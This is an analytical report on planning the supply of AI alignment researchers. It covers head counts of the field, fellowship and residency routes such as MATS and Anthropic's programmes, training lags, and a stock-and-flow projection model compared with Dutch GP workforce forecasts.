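# Planning the supply of AI alignment researchers when expertise takes years to build

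## Who alignment researchers are and how many there are

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. It is part of AI safety, a wider field that also covers the security of AI systems, tests for dangerous abilities, and work on law and policy. Most alignment researchers have a background in computer science, and most of their work is experimental. They train or probe language models and measure what happens. Some work on interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model's network that produce its answers. Others look for ways to supervise models on tasks that people cannot easily check, or write tests to detect whether a model deceives its users. A smaller group works on mathematical theory.

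Some alignment researchers work on safety teams at AI laboratories such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Many of the others work at nonprofits such as Redwood Research, which studies ways to keep an untrustworthy model from doing harm, and METR, which tests what new models can do. Universities also host research groups, such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. Governments entered the field late; the UK's AI Security Institute dates from 2023. A few start-ups, such as the interpretability company Goodfire, also employ researchers.

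The laboratories pay their researchers out of revenue and investment, and governments pay theirs out of taxes. Much of the rest of the field depends on a handful of donors. The largest has been Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, which draws mainly on the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Researchers thanked Open Philanthropy in 120 of the safety papers that the three main machine learning conferences accepted between 2019 and 2026. They thanked the next philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, in 10. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, also lists employees of the frontier laboratories and the OpenAI Foundation as funders, and suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, are heavily exposed to AI investments as well. If that is right, a crash in the value of AI companies would reduce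 the donors' wealth and the laboratories' hiring budgets at the same time.

### The planning problem

Anyone who funds the training of alignment researchers has to choose people years before they become useful. By then, their methods may be out of date, and there may be more or fewer jobs than expected.

A secondary school faces the same problem on a small scale. Suppose it has 40 teachers. This is its stock, the number of people in post at a given date. During the year four teachers leave and six arrive, and these flows bring the stock to 42 by next September. Attrition, the share of the stock that leaves in a year, is 10%. Now the head hears that a builder may put up a large housing estate nearby, which would bring in enough children to need ten more teachers. Someone who starts training today will be ready to teach in perhaps four years. This delay between the decision to train a person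 and that person's useful work is the training lag. Because of it, the head has to decide before knowing whether the estate will be built or how soon it will fill. If it fills up in two years, the new teachers will come too late, and if the builder drops the plan, ten people will have trained for jobs that do not exist.

In alignment research, advanced AI plays the role of the housing estate. AI timelines are estimates of when AI will transform the world. Careful forecasters give them as probabilities spread over many years, because a single date hides how unsure everyone is. Alignment research also has a difficulty that the school does not, because AI may take over much of the research, and the need for people could fall at about the time the trainees arrive.

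A plan of this kind starts from the stock, and for alignment research even that number is in dispute.

### The 2025 head count

The fullest public count, by Stephen McAleese in September 2025, came to about 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTEs), with about 600 in technical AI safety and about 500 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. One FTE is one person's full working time, so two people who each give half their week to safety research make one FTE. In 2022 McAleese had estimated 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs. Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, reached much the same total for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, raising an earlier estimate from 300 to 400.

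McAleese's technical list covers interpretability, evaluations, AI security and several other specialities, without counting alignment researchers separately. Nobody has published a good way to separate alignment from related fields, so the technical figure is the closest planners can get to a count of alignment researchers.

McAleese searched for organisations with Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, and listed them in a spreadsheet with the year each began and an estimate of its FTEs. Each estimate was what McAleese described as an intuitive guess, made after checking the organisation's team page, LinkedIn and the names on its publications. Safety staff at the big laboratories are hard to tell from everyone else, so McAleese based those guesses on published research agendas and output. The technical list has 70 entries, including the UK AI Security Institute with 50 FTEs,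 Anthropic with 40, METR with 31 and Google DeepMind with 30. More than half of the entries have five FTEs or fewer, and a few consist of one person. Two versions of the dataset are in circulation, with 620 and 604 active technical FTEs. A reader noticed that the nonprofit Apart Research appeared twice, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40, and McAleese agreed to remove the duplicate.

McAleese then fitted curves to the yearly totals from 2010 to 2025. An exponential fitted the technical field best, with the number of organisations growing 24% a year and FTEs 21%. At 21%, a field of 620 gains about 130 people in the next year, net of departures, and doubles in a little over three and a half years. The non-technical totals were closer to a straight line.

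The growth rate is less reliable than the total. McAleese had no record of how large each organisation was in earlier years, so the model gives every organisation its 2025 size from the year it began. It therefore counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010 and 40 at Anthropic from 2021 onwards, and all of its growth comes from new organisations opening. The model has roughly 50 people in the field in 2015, but a reader who was working in it then remembered at most 30, and McAleese accepted that 50 was too high. Overestimating the early years makes growth look slower than it was. The list may also leave out organisations that have closed, since it has only three closures in 15 years, and such omissions would make growth look faster than it was. McAleese's totals of 300 in 2022 and 600 in 2025 imply growth of 26% a year, though part of that rise comes from better searching. McAleese's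 2022 growth model underestimated the 2025 total by about a fifth.

Another reader thought growth was already slowing, with 2025 looking like the upper part of an S-curve. McAleese replied that the year was not over and that some organisations founded that year were still missing from the data.

### What the critics said

The main objection came from a researcher at CHAI, who thought McAleese had counted people at AI safety organisations and presented the result as the number of people working on AI safety. Plenty of academics work on safety more or less full-time without using the label or belonging to a listed organisation. The researcher also said that the list omitted many Chinese groups, including some with "AI safety" in their names, and gave CHAI 10 FTEs when the correct figure was about 18. There was some overcounting too, because not everyone at a safety organisation does safety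 work, but the researcher expected the undercount to be larger.

McAleese counted 25 non-technical full-time equivalents at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge institute. A member of the centre said this was an overcount, because its work ranges over ethics and the humanities and perhaps a quarter of it concerned the risks of very advanced AI.

McAleese conceded most of this. The total was a proxy, and it left out, for instance, a language-model researcher who splits the week evenly between ordinary benchmarks and alignment methods. McAleese considered adding an "other" category, offered to lower the Cambridge figure, and asked readers to name missing organisations. Another critic noticed that McAleese's figures for past years rose with each revision, and inferred that the current one might be too low by 50 to 100%. McAleese attributed the revisions to a longer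 list of organisations and to the assumption that each organisation's size is constant. The longer list suggests that the next search will find more organisations, but the constant-size assumption is a quirk of the model and is not evidence that the current figure leaves people out.

Conference papers give some idea of how many researchers work outside the well-known safety organisations. ICLR and ICML, two of the three main machine learning conferences, accepted 11,979 papers in 2026, and a language model that read the titles and abstracts classed 999 of them as AI safety. Of the 954 with full texts available, only 150 had a visible link to a known safety organisation or funder. The other five in six came from people whom a list of safety organisations would probably miss. However, these figures count papers rather than researchers, and the classifier used a broad definition of AI safety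 that included work on making image recognisers hard to fool. Many of these academics will also go back to other topics next year.

### Counts from 2026

The closest successor is a survey that the training programme MATS commissioned in spring 2026. The contractor tried to find every organisation in AI safety and establish its headcount and yearly spending, mostly from public information. MATS owns the data and planned to publish a formal report later in the year. The contractor's own *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026) give no total, but they explain why one is so hard to get. One man held senior leadership or advisory roles at four organisations because he had helped to fund them. The contractor had worked full-time on the AI safety field for weeks but was not included in any organisation's headcount. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative handles research expenses for 26 groups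 and pays living stipends to some researchers, but only part of its work concerns AI. Non-Trivial, a programme for young researchers, devotes between 10 and 25% of its effort to AI risk. Safe Superintelligence, a company with an estimated 50 employees and $3 billion raised, has published almost nothing that would show outsiders what those employees do.

Olson (2026) separately estimated safety staffing at four AI laboratories in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg column from March. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's short summary of the column, Olson counted roughly 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees.

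Olson's count of 373 is surprisingly large compared with McAleese's list, which had 85 technical FTEs at the same companies and no entry for xAI. The gap is widest at OpenAI, where McAleese counted 15 and Olson about 200. Six months of hiring cannot account for that. A difference in what counts as "safety" is a likelier explanation. McAleese tried to include only teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability, whereas a company's safety staff may also include people who enforce usage rules or filter harmful requests. McAleese's total would rise from 620 to about 900 if all of Olson's 373 were technical researchers, but some surely are not.

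AI developers in general are easier to count than alignment researchers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, trained a classifier to recognise AI development roles in American job advertisements from 2010 to early 2026, found about 1.6 million of them, and estimated the size of the workforce from a database of employee profiles. That approach depends on job descriptions that name the relevant skills. Alignment researchers often have general titles such as "research scientist" or "postdoctoral fellow", and there are so few of them that even a low rate of misclassification would make the estimate unreliable.

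The estimate of 600 technical FTEs in late 2025 is more likely too low than too high, so a range of 600 to 1,000 better reflects what is known. The difference matters for planning because 200 recruits would enlarge a field of 600 by a third but a field of 1,000 by a fifth, and the larger field would have proportionally more experienced people to teach them.

### How people get in

It is easier to see how many people are entering the field than how many already work in it, because most of the programmes that bring people in advertise. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), dated 4 November, lists programmes open to people from outside the usual academic and laboratory channels. Most of the programme terms below come from that map. The Anthropic Fellows entry follows Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Fellows Program* and describes the programme at launch. The figures for part-time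 projects and doctorates are only typical values.

| Route | Example | Length | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course | ARENA, London | 4–5 weeks, full-time | None; travel, lodging and meals covered |
| Part-time project | SPAR, AI Safety Camp | About 3 months, beside a job or studies | Usually none |
| Fellowship | MATS, Berkeley and London | 12 weeks, with an optional 6–12 months more | $1,250 a week, plus housing or a housing stipend |
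| Fellowship | LASR Labs, London | 13 weeks | £15,000 |
| Fellowship | Astra, Berkeley | 5 months | $8,400 a month |
| Laboratory fellowship | Anthropic Fellows Program | 6 months | Funded |
| Laboratory residency | Anthropic Residency | 6 weeks to 6 months | Paid |
| Independent residency | MATS Residency | 6–24 months | $155,000–285,000 a year |
| Doctorate | University research groups | About 3–6 years | Student stipend |
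| Direct hiring | Laboratories, nonprofits, government institutes | No set training period | Full salary |

These routes serve different people. ARENA teaches engineers the technical skills that the fellowships expect, and puts its whole curriculum online for people who do not get a place. MATS, LASR and Astra pair newcomers with mentors or small teams to produce research. The two residencies are for people who can already do or lead research. Anthropic's is for established technical leaders, and MATS expects its residents to pursue their own agendas largely independently. Both residencies come close to what planners call conversion, which means bringing in experienced people from other fields rather than training beginners. The *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* single out Impact Academy, which works only on conversion, finding established professionals and helping them move into AI safety.

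Experienced researchers who move into alignment from other fields are paid more than beginners. A MATS fellow's stipend would come to $65,000 over a full year, and the lowest salary in the MATS Residency is more than twice that. A funder with a fixed budget can pay for several beginners with the money needed for one experienced researcher, not counting the time of the people who must supervise the beginners.

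Places are scarce at every level. cleverhack cites acceptance rates of 3–10% at the selective full-time programmes and nearer 20% at the part-time remote ones. The Anthropic Fellows Program accepts about 1.6% of more than 2,000 applications, or some 30 people. Even so, an April 2026 estimate had 2,000 to 2,500 people finishing AI safety fellowships that year, about twice McAleese's count of everyone already working in the field. The fellowship total can be this large because some fellows go through several programmes in a row, others return to their previous work, and many may find jobs at places that no list of safety organisations includes. A planner who counted each fellowship place as one new researcher would expect the field to triple within a year.

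The programmes also determine, well in advance, what newcomers will know. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg collected the projects on offer at MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp, and describes each as a senior researcher's bet on what will matter. Even the fastest routes take a while to produce researchers trained on these projects. Applications for MATS's winter 2027 cohort closed on 6 September 2026. The twelve-week programme runs from 19 January 2027 to April, and fellows who take the longest extension will finish in spring 2028.

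## How long it takes to train an alignment researcher

People become useful in alignment research in stages. With a good supervisor, a newcomer can often produce useful work within months by running experiments the supervisor suggests. Learning to choose a problem and finish a project alone takes longer, and learning to set a research agenda and guide others takes longer still. Because each stage takes a different amount of time to reach, a planner has to know which one matters. If the field is short of people who can tell which experiments are worth running, a programme that trains more people to run them will not help much.

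### Time to a first contribution

The best evidence concerns the first few months. Anthropic planned a six-month pilot of its Fellows Program for 10 to 15 people. The programme now lasts four months, and more than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025. Anthropic reports that over 65% of them have published work from their fellowship. One project found that a model can pass on a trait through seemingly unrelated data. A "student" model came to prefer owls after being trained on number sequences generated by a "teacher" model that preferred owls.

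The fellowship lasts four months. A funder waits longer, because applications for the January cohort closed on 18 October, about seven months before those fellows will finish. The MATS fellowship takes about as long, from its September deadline to the end of its winter programme in April. Neither figure includes the time needed to find mentors and money for a new programme.

The fellows also work on projects proposed by Anthropic's mentors, and each gets about $15,000 a month for computing. Most arrive with relevant skills. Anthropic requires no doctorate or machine-learning experience, and MATS says much the same. In practice, though, MATS applicants need some research output, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview with MATS's co-executive director Ryan Kidd. The few months of a fellowship therefore come at the end of a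 much longer education.

A survey of MATS alumni from the third quarter of 2025 gives a rough idea of how publications build up afterwards. MATS received 123 replies and broke down the 106 that came from its fourth and later cohorts. Combined into three groups, they look like this:

| Most recent cohort | Respondents | Published since MATS | Paper at a top conference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 to summer 2024 | 43 | 79% | 47% |
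| Winter 2024–25 | 30 | 73% | 30% |
| Summer 2025 | 33 | 36% | 18% |

The summer 2025 fellows' low figures are unsurprising because they had barely finished. Nearly three quarters of the winter respondents had published something within about nine months of starting, but papers at top conferences took longer. All these percentages are probably too high, because the survey was voluntary and alumni who were doing well had more reason to answer. A publication can also be modest. In an earlier survey, the most common kind was a post on LessWrong, a web forum where many alignment researchers discuss their work.

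### Time to independent work

Nobody seems to have measured how long it takes to become an independent alignment researcher. The nearest thing to evidence is the length of the programmes meant to train such researchers, which reflects their designers' opinions.

About three quarters of MATS fellows stay on for an extension after the initial 12 weeks. In one cohort, MATS counted 75 out of 98. This suggests that 12 weeks is too short for most fellows, although some may stay because the extension is funded and they have not found a job. MATS says the extension lasts 6 to 12 months, which brings the total to between 9 and 15 months. The new MATS Residency allows more time. One of its tracks, Anchor, offers capable researchers a two-year staff post to develop their own research agenda, as an alternative to a postdoc or a three-to-six-year doctorate.

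A planner can reasonably assume that training someone who has already completed a fellowship takes one to two years, but should also try the calculation with four.

In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 29% of respondents said they were conducting alignment research independently. This meant they had no employer, which is little evidence of whether they could work well without guidance. One of them called being an independent researcher "incredibly grueling and lonesome".

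### Time to setting an agenda and guiding others

A few people get this far very quickly. Kidd says 10% of the alumni who finished MATS before 2025 have founded AI safety organisations or teams. Marius Hobbhahn went from the fellowship to running Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and now mentors MATS fellows. MATS's own leadership estimates that the programme's most important results, including new research organisations and leading roles in existing ones, typically appear 6 to 18 months after it ends. That estimate describes the alumni who succeeded. The 90% who haven't founded an organisation or team may need many more years, or may never want to lead one.

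Founding an organisation is also an imperfect sign that someone can guide others. The alumni who replied in 2024 benefited most from mentors with plenty of time and mentoring experience, and least from mentors who lacked either. This suggests people learn to supervise by doing it, but there are no published figures on how many years that takes. The delay matters more because supervisors are already scarce.

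Kidd divides researchers into three types. Connectors define new agendas and often found organisations, iterators develop an agenda through experiments, and amplifiers help research teams grow. Employers have mostly wanted iterators, whom fellowships train well. Kidd thinks this demand is starting to change, because organisations are getting bigger and AI coding agents have made the engineering easier. If employers come to want the other two types more, the four-month figure will matter less to planners and the lags for which there is no data will matter more.

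### Physicians and engineers

An American physician normally spends four years at university, four at medical school and three to seven in residency. Residents treat patients under supervision from the start, so physicians begin useful work after about eight years and practise independently after 11 to 15. An engineer can start work after a four-year degree. Some kinds of engineering require a licence to approve designs, and getting one usually takes about four more years of supervised work, but many engineers never need one.

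These totals start when a student enters university, whereas a fellowship takes people who have usually finished a degree. The comparison is fairer if the count starts at a first degree for everyone:

| Route | Useful work under supervision | Independent work |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | At once | About 4 years, where the job needs a licence |
| Alignment researcher, by fellowship | Under a year for someone ready to apply | Perhaps 1–2 years (opinion only) |
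| Alignment researcher, by doctorate | During the doctorate | 3–6 years |
| Physician | 4 years | 7–11 years |

The time it takes to train an alignment researcher is much closer to that for an engineer than for a doctor. A funder who trains too few people this year can partly correct the mistake next year, while a country that admits too few medical students will feel the effects for a decade. But medical planners can count the students in each year of medical school and estimate when they will be able to practise alone. Alignment research has no licence or final examination, so nobody can count how many researchers have become independent or say when the next group will.

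### What MATS does for its fellows

MATS trains its fellows, but it also selects people who are already good at alignment research or soon will be, and it brings some people into the field from others. The success of its alumni is therefore not enough to show how much they learned there.

The autumn 2026 MATS cohort had 10 weeks instead of the usual 12. In 2025 MATS took 100 fellows in each of its two cohorts, and Kidd planned to raise that to 120 in 2026. MATS also added a third yearly cohort. For summer 2026, MATS (2026) counted about 2,200 applicants and 120 offers, or about one offer for every 18 applicants.

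The programme's best-known result is that about 80% of alumni work in AI safety, a figure Kidd gives for people who finished before 2025. MATS now gives 75% for those who finished before 2026. The newer figure includes people who have had less time to find jobs, so the drop need not mean that the programme has got worse.

In the 2024 survey, 78% of the 72 alumni who answered were working on alignment, but only 46% of those eligible answered. The share among all eligible alumni could therefore have been anywhere from 36%, if none of the others worked on alignment, to 90%, if all of them did. MATS said at the time that it was also looking up where every former fellow worked, which is a better method because it does not depend on who chooses to answer.

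The 2025 survey is no better on this point. Its summary gives the share of respondents working for AI safety organisations as 50% to 80% or more, while its table gives 83% to 100%, depending on the cohort. The table also puts all 18 respondents in the newest group at frontier laboratories and 94% of them at AI safety organisations. Either the categories overlap or the coding went wrong, and in both cases the job figures are not reliable enough to use in a plan.

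Respondents also named the benefits they got from MATS. More skill was the most common, with 32 mentions, followed by a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from their mentor (21). The written summary's conclusion that résumés and connections mattered more than skill is fair if the last three answers are added together, but wrong if each is taken separately. All these benefits help a fellow get a job, but not all of them add to what the field can do. If two candidates are equally good and only one has a MATS mentor's reference, that candidate may get the post because of it, but the field gains one researcher either way. The reference may also save the employer a lot of time.

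MATS is not very good at predicting which of its fellows will do well. In three cohorts, application data explained 8 to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of the fellows. Scores on a standard coding test predicted who got in but were almost unrelated to the ratings. Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues found a similar pattern among students training to be both physicians and scientists. Nothing in the students' applications predicted how they would perform in the programme or where they would later work, even when the top fifth was compared with the bottom fifth.

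The data compare only people who got in, so they don't show that selection hardly matters or that training explains the alumni's success. Height is a poor guide to who will score most in a professional basketball team because all the players are tall, but it still has a lot to do with who becomes a professional. MATS's figures do suggest that the last applicants admitted and the first rejected are probably much alike, so comparing them could help show what the programme adds.

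### What a comparison group would show

Suppose that 100 people complete a fellowship and 80 of them are working in AI safety 18 months later, compared with 60 of 100 similar applicants who just missed a place. The fellowship has added about 20 people to the field, since the other 60 would probably have entered it anyway. Kidd puts the cost of each additional MATS fellow at $40,800, so the group would cost about $4.1 million, or some $204,000 for each researcher gained. Dividing the cost by all 80 would give $51,000.

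Even those 20 may not all be extra researchers for the field. If equally good candidates would otherwise have filled their jobs, the fellowship mainly changed who holds those jobs. Finding out would mean asking employers whom they would have hired instead.

Kidd would object that MATS exists mainly to get people into the field faster. If all 80 would have entered anyway, but six months later, the programme has still added 40 years of research work, at a cost of about $100,000 for each year. It is unclear whether MATS speeds people up that much. In the 2024 survey, 10% of alumni thought that it had brought forward a publication by more than six months, and another 14% thought by one to six months. Seventy-eight per cent said that their publication possibly or probably would not have happened without MATS, but that includes people who said only "possibly", and people are poor judges of what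 they would otherwise have done. Thirty per cent would have come without any stipend, and people that keen might well have found another way into the field.

An evaluation specialist who audited 17 AI safety training programmes in 2026 found that none had published a comparison group. The specialist proposed comparing applicants just above and just below the cut-off for admission, a method known as regression discontinuity. A difference of a few points in application scores is mostly luck, so the two groups should differ little except in whether they attended the programme.

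MATS has the data for a study like this. An evaluator could take the 63 or so people on the summer 2026 waiting list, compare those who never got a place with the fellows whom mentors had ranked lowest, and use public profiles to see what both groups were doing 18 months later. Comparing applicants just above and below the cut-off for the final stage would not work. The roughly 600 applicants with the highest scores reached that stage, but mentors hardly ever chose people from the bottom of that group, so applicants on both sides of the line had almost no chance of a fellowship. With about 60 people in each group, a measured gap of 20 percentage points between the waiting list and the lowest-ranked fellows could reflect a true gap of anything from about 4 to 36. Combining several cohorts would narrow that range. Some people on the waiting list will have joined other fellowships in the meantime,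 so the comparison would show what MATS adds beyond the alternatives, which is what a funder choosing between programmes needs to know.

A lottery among applicants who are nearly tied would give stronger evidence. Kidd objects that mentors are volunteers who want to choose their own fellows, and that there is too little time before advanced AI arrives to risk a weaker cohort. These are fair objections to a lottery, but they don't apply to a study of past applicants, which wouldn't affect who gets in.

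Comparing people near the cut-off reveals little about a programme's total value if a few outstanding fellows account for most of it. Those fellows are also the most likely to have succeeded without MATS, so it is hard to tell whether the comparison overstates or understates that value. But people near the cut-off are the right ones to study for a funder deciding whether to pay for 20 more places.

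### Conversion from other fields

Retraining senior people from other fields could shorten the longest of the lags. A physics professor who has run a laboratory for 15 years already knows how to plan research and bring on junior colleagues, and may only need to learn about AI. Anthropic is trying this with its Residency, for which applications closed on 22 November 2026. The Residency lasts six weeks, three months or six months. It is meant for professors in quantitative subjects, technical founders and senior engineers who want to move into the field full-time, and requires no background in machine learning. Anthropic argues that AI research increasingly depends on framing an agenda and judging what is worth doing, and that senior people in other quantitative fields are often good at both.

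There is some support for this, since many of today's senior AI researchers began as physicists, mathematicians or neuroscientists, but that group leaves out the people who tried to switch and failed. Good judgment in physics may also depend on knowing a lot of physics, so some of it may not carry over. Nobody can tell yet how these residents will do. Anthropic does not expect them to arrive as experts and gives each of them a mentor and time for private study, so people who switch fields also need supervision.

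At the Residency's rate of $350,000 to $500,000 a year, six months' pay for one resident would cover four to six more MATS fellows. A convert could still be worth the money if they are leading a team within a year or two and most of the fellows are not. There are likely to be few converts in any case, since the MATS Residency, which has a track for experienced people from adjacent fields, will take at most 30 residents a year across all its tracks.

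Some placements that seem to retrain experts from other fields as alignment researchers may add little to alignment research. Anthropic's *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* describes a four-month placement at the company for philosophers, economists and lawyers, but their main task is to test and improve how well its model Claude reasons about their own subjects. A planner should count these fellows towards the supply of alignment researchers only if they go on to alignment work.

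For many mid-career entrants, getting hired takes longer than learning the subject. Researchers interviewed 18 experienced professionals trying to move into AI safety, along with seven leaders and recruiters from the field. The professionals averaged 15 years of experience, and most had put hundreds of hours into applications, courses and conferences. One went through eight stages of selection for a job managing a small team. The process took eight months, which is longer than Anthropic's longest residency. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post, yet interviewees also described posts that stayed open for months.

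Candidates and employers explained this differently. Candidates complained that employers wanted familiarity with the AI safety community and could not judge experience gained elsewhere, and three organisations admitted to having trouble with outside credentials. Another organisation found that people with impressive operational résumés did surprisingly badly in work trials. Both accounts may be true. The interviews are limited evidence about alignment research because most of the professionals came from areas such as policy, law and operations. Many had also volunteered after reading an article about the field's hiring problems, and people who moved into the field easily had less reason to take part. Even so, a plan to retrain professionals from other fields should allow for the months they spend looking for a job as well as those spent in a residency.

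Mathematics may become a new source of alignment researchers. AI has recently solved many famous mathematical problems, which may lead some young mathematicians to doubt their prospects in academia and look for other work. Many of them already have much of the research training that a beginner lacks, and mathematicians have done well in Anthropic's fellowship. But some who doubt their prospects will stay in academia anyway, and banks and software companies will also recruit those who leave.

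## Projecting supply by counting entrants and leavers

To project how many doctors a country will have in ten years, planners start with the number it has now. For each year, they subtract the doctors likely to retire, leave or die, and add those likely to finish training, arrive from abroad or return after a break. In *Why Health Workforce Projections Are Worth Doing*, Forte (2023) calls this a stock-and-flow model. Forte also describes more elaborate methods, such as simulating each doctor's working life, but these need data that are often missing even for physicians, so the simple model is the only practical one for alignment researchers.

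The result is a projection, a calculation of what follows if certain assumptions hold, whereas a forecast also includes the claim that they will hold.

### The stock-and-flow equation

For one year, the calculation is:

S(t+1) = S(t) − a × S(t) + c × w × B(t+1−L) + D(t)

- S(t) is the stock in year t, in full-time equivalents.
- a is the yearly rate of attrition.
- L is the training lag in years.
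- B(t+1−L) is the number of people who began training one lag before year t+1.
- c is the share of those beginners who finish.
- w is the share of finishers who take up work in the field.
- D(t) is the number who enter during the year without the training, such as experienced researchers whom a laboratory hires directly.

Van Greuningen, Batenburg and Van der Velden (2013), in *The accuracy of general practitioner workforce projections*, illustrate the method with invented figures for Dutch general practitioners (GPs). There are 10,000 GPs in 2006, and 2,000 of them leave by 2011. In that time 4,200 people enter Dutch training. Of these, 95% finish, and 85% of those who finish go to work as GPs, which adds about 3,390. Another 250 come from abroad and 80% of them take up work, which adds 200. The total for 2011 is then about 11,590. (The paper rounds the whole inflow to 4,000 and gets 12,000.)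 Nearly one in five of those who start training never work as GPs, so a planner who counted every trainee as a future GP would overestimate the supply by about 800.

If training takes L years, everyone who will qualify within the next L years has already started, so a planner projecting that far ahead is mostly counting people already working or in training. Longer projections depend on training decisions that nobody has made yet. Medical planners can rely on such counts for most of a decade ahead. Alignment fellowships take less than a year, so alignment planners can rely on them for only about one year, which makes their long projections more speculative.

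### What data exist

Dutch planners can fill in nearly every term. A research institute keeps a database of all the country's GPs, with their age, sex, position and date of first accreditation going back to 1975, and the training institutions supply completion rates. The data on alignment researchers are much thinner:

| What the planner needs | What exists for alignment research |
|---|---|
| Stock (S) | McAleese's list, with a plausible range of 600 to 1,000 |
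| Beginners (B) | Cohort sizes for some fellowships, no total for doctorates |
| Training lag (L) | Under a year for fellowships, 3–6 years for doctorates |
| Share who finish (c) | No figure for the field as a whole |
| Share who take up work (w) | Figures for MATS alumni |
| Direct entrants (D) | No figure for the field as a whole |
| Attrition (a) | No figure for the field as a whole |

The *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* provides one usable figure for the share who take up work. About five months after the programme, 61% of the fellows were working full-time on AI safety and 22% were doing some safety-related work. These fellows had stayed on for the extension, so the share for a whole cohort may well differ.

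Attrition is the worst gap in the data. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 alumni profiles from nine fellowships, lists the share still in the field one, two or three years later as an open question. MATS's figure of about 80% of alumni working in AI safety doesn't measure attrition, because the other 20% include both people who left and people who never entered. Measuring it would require looking up the same cohort twice. If 80% were in the field after one year and 65% after three, about 10% of those remaining would be leaving each year.

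Planners can also easily mistake a move for a departure. McAleese's technical list records the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as closing in 2024, but the non-technical list includes it as an advocacy group from the same year. Anyone there who switched from research to advocacy left the technical stock without leaving AI safety. A researcher who moves from a nonprofit to a laboratory's alignment team remains in both, although the nonprofit has lost someone.

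### How many people must enter

Growth of 21% a year would add 130 people to McAleese's 620 technical FTEs in the first year. This is a net figure, so the field must also replace everyone who leaves. Assuming 10% attrition, 62 people would leave that year and about 192 would have to enter.

The field needs 161 entrants if 5% of researchers leave and 254 if 20% leave. A funder who looked only at the net growth of 130 would underestimate the number of entrants needed in all three cases.

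The next step is to work back from entrants to trainees. If all 192 entrants came through fellowships, every fellow finished, and 61% then found full-time work in the field, about 315 people would have had to start a fellowship one lag earlier. If 80% found work, 240 would have been enough.

These numbers are far below the 2,000 to 2,500 people expected to finish AI safety fellowships in 2026. If 61% of just 2,000 fellows became full-time researchers, the field would gain 1,220 entrants, more than six times the number the growth rate implies. A new count using McAleese's definition would then come to nearly 1,800 technical FTEs. If the true number of entrants is nearer 192, fewer than one in ten fellowship places produces an additional researcher whom McAleese would count.

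Repeat fellowships explain only some of the sixfold gap, since 139 of the 647 alumni in the nine-fellowship analysis had done more than one. Some of the 2,000 to 2,500 fellows train for policy work rather than technical research. The rest of the gap probably comes from fellows who leave the field or work somewhere not on McAleese's list, unless the field is growing much faster than 21%. A planner would want to know which of these explain the gap before paying for more places.

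### How the choice of curve comes to dominate

Carrying the sum forward to 2035 requires an assumption about how the number of entrants will change. Three simple assumptions all give 750 people in 2026, and then diverge:

| Year | Growth of 21% a year | 130 more people each year | 192 entrants a year, 10% attrition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 620 | 620 | 620 |
| 2026 | 750 | 750 | 750 |
| 2028 | 1,100 | 1,010 | 970 |
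| 2030 | 1,610 | 1,270 | 1,150 |
| 2035 | 4,170 | 1,920 | 1,470 |

The exponential and straight-line projections start from the same data and give the same figure for the first year. The exponential is only 9% higher in 2028 but more than twice as high by 2035.

Someone planning three years ahead would gain more from a better count of current researchers than from settling whether growth is exponential or linear. Starting from 1,000 researchers instead of 620 raises every exponential figure by 61%, and the exponential and linear projections do not differ by that much until 2033.

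The three assumptions are easier to judge by the entrants they require than by the totals. With 10% attrition, exponential growth requires about 1,070 entrants in its final year. Even straight-line growth requires entrants to rise from 192 to about 310, because a bigger field loses more people. If entrants stay at 192, growth slows, as in the last column.

Exponential growth is plausible for as long as each new group of researchers goes on to train others and funding grows with their numbers. If the number of mentors or the budget is fixed, a constant number of entrants is more realistic. McAleese's data can't settle which assumption is better, because although an exponential curve fitted the totals for technical researchers best, a curve that fits the past 15 years may still predict the next ten poorly.

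The growth rate is also uncertain. In McAleese's 2022 model, the field grew at 28% a year, which would turn 620 people into about 7,320 by 2035. Part of the difference between 28% and 21% comes from a change of method. In 2022 McAleese assumed that every organisation had grown steadily from zero to its current size. The 2025 model uses constant sizes, which make growth look slower, so the difference between the rates is not good evidence that growth has slowed. The two rates give totals for 2035 that differ by more than 3,000 people, which shows how much a long projection can depend on a small technical choice.

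### How well the method works for Dutch doctors

The Netherlands has used a stock-and-flow model since 2000 to advise its health ministry on how many doctors to train. Van Greuningen and colleagues backtested the GP part of the model, using old data to see how well it would have projected the number of GPs in each year from 1998 to 2011. They started each projection from the number of GPs 5, 10 or 15 years earlier (the projection horizon). They estimated flows such as retirement from averages over the 5, 10 or 15 years before that starting point (the base period). The three horizons and three base periods make nine combinations, each with 14 target years.

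They made one important exception, using the actual number of people starting GP training instead of an average of past numbers. The ministry had been adjusting the intake based partly on the model's output, so an average would have mixed up errors in the method with the effects of policy.

For each combination they added up the errors over the 14 years, ignoring whether they were too high or too low, and divided by the total number of GPs observed:

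| Horizon | 5-year base period | 10-year base period | 15-year base period | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.9% | 3.0% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| 10 years | 4.9% | 7.0% | 9.1% | 7.0% |
| 15 years | 9.0% | 12.4% | 14.9% | 12.1% |
| Average | 5.3% | 7.5% | 9.4% | |

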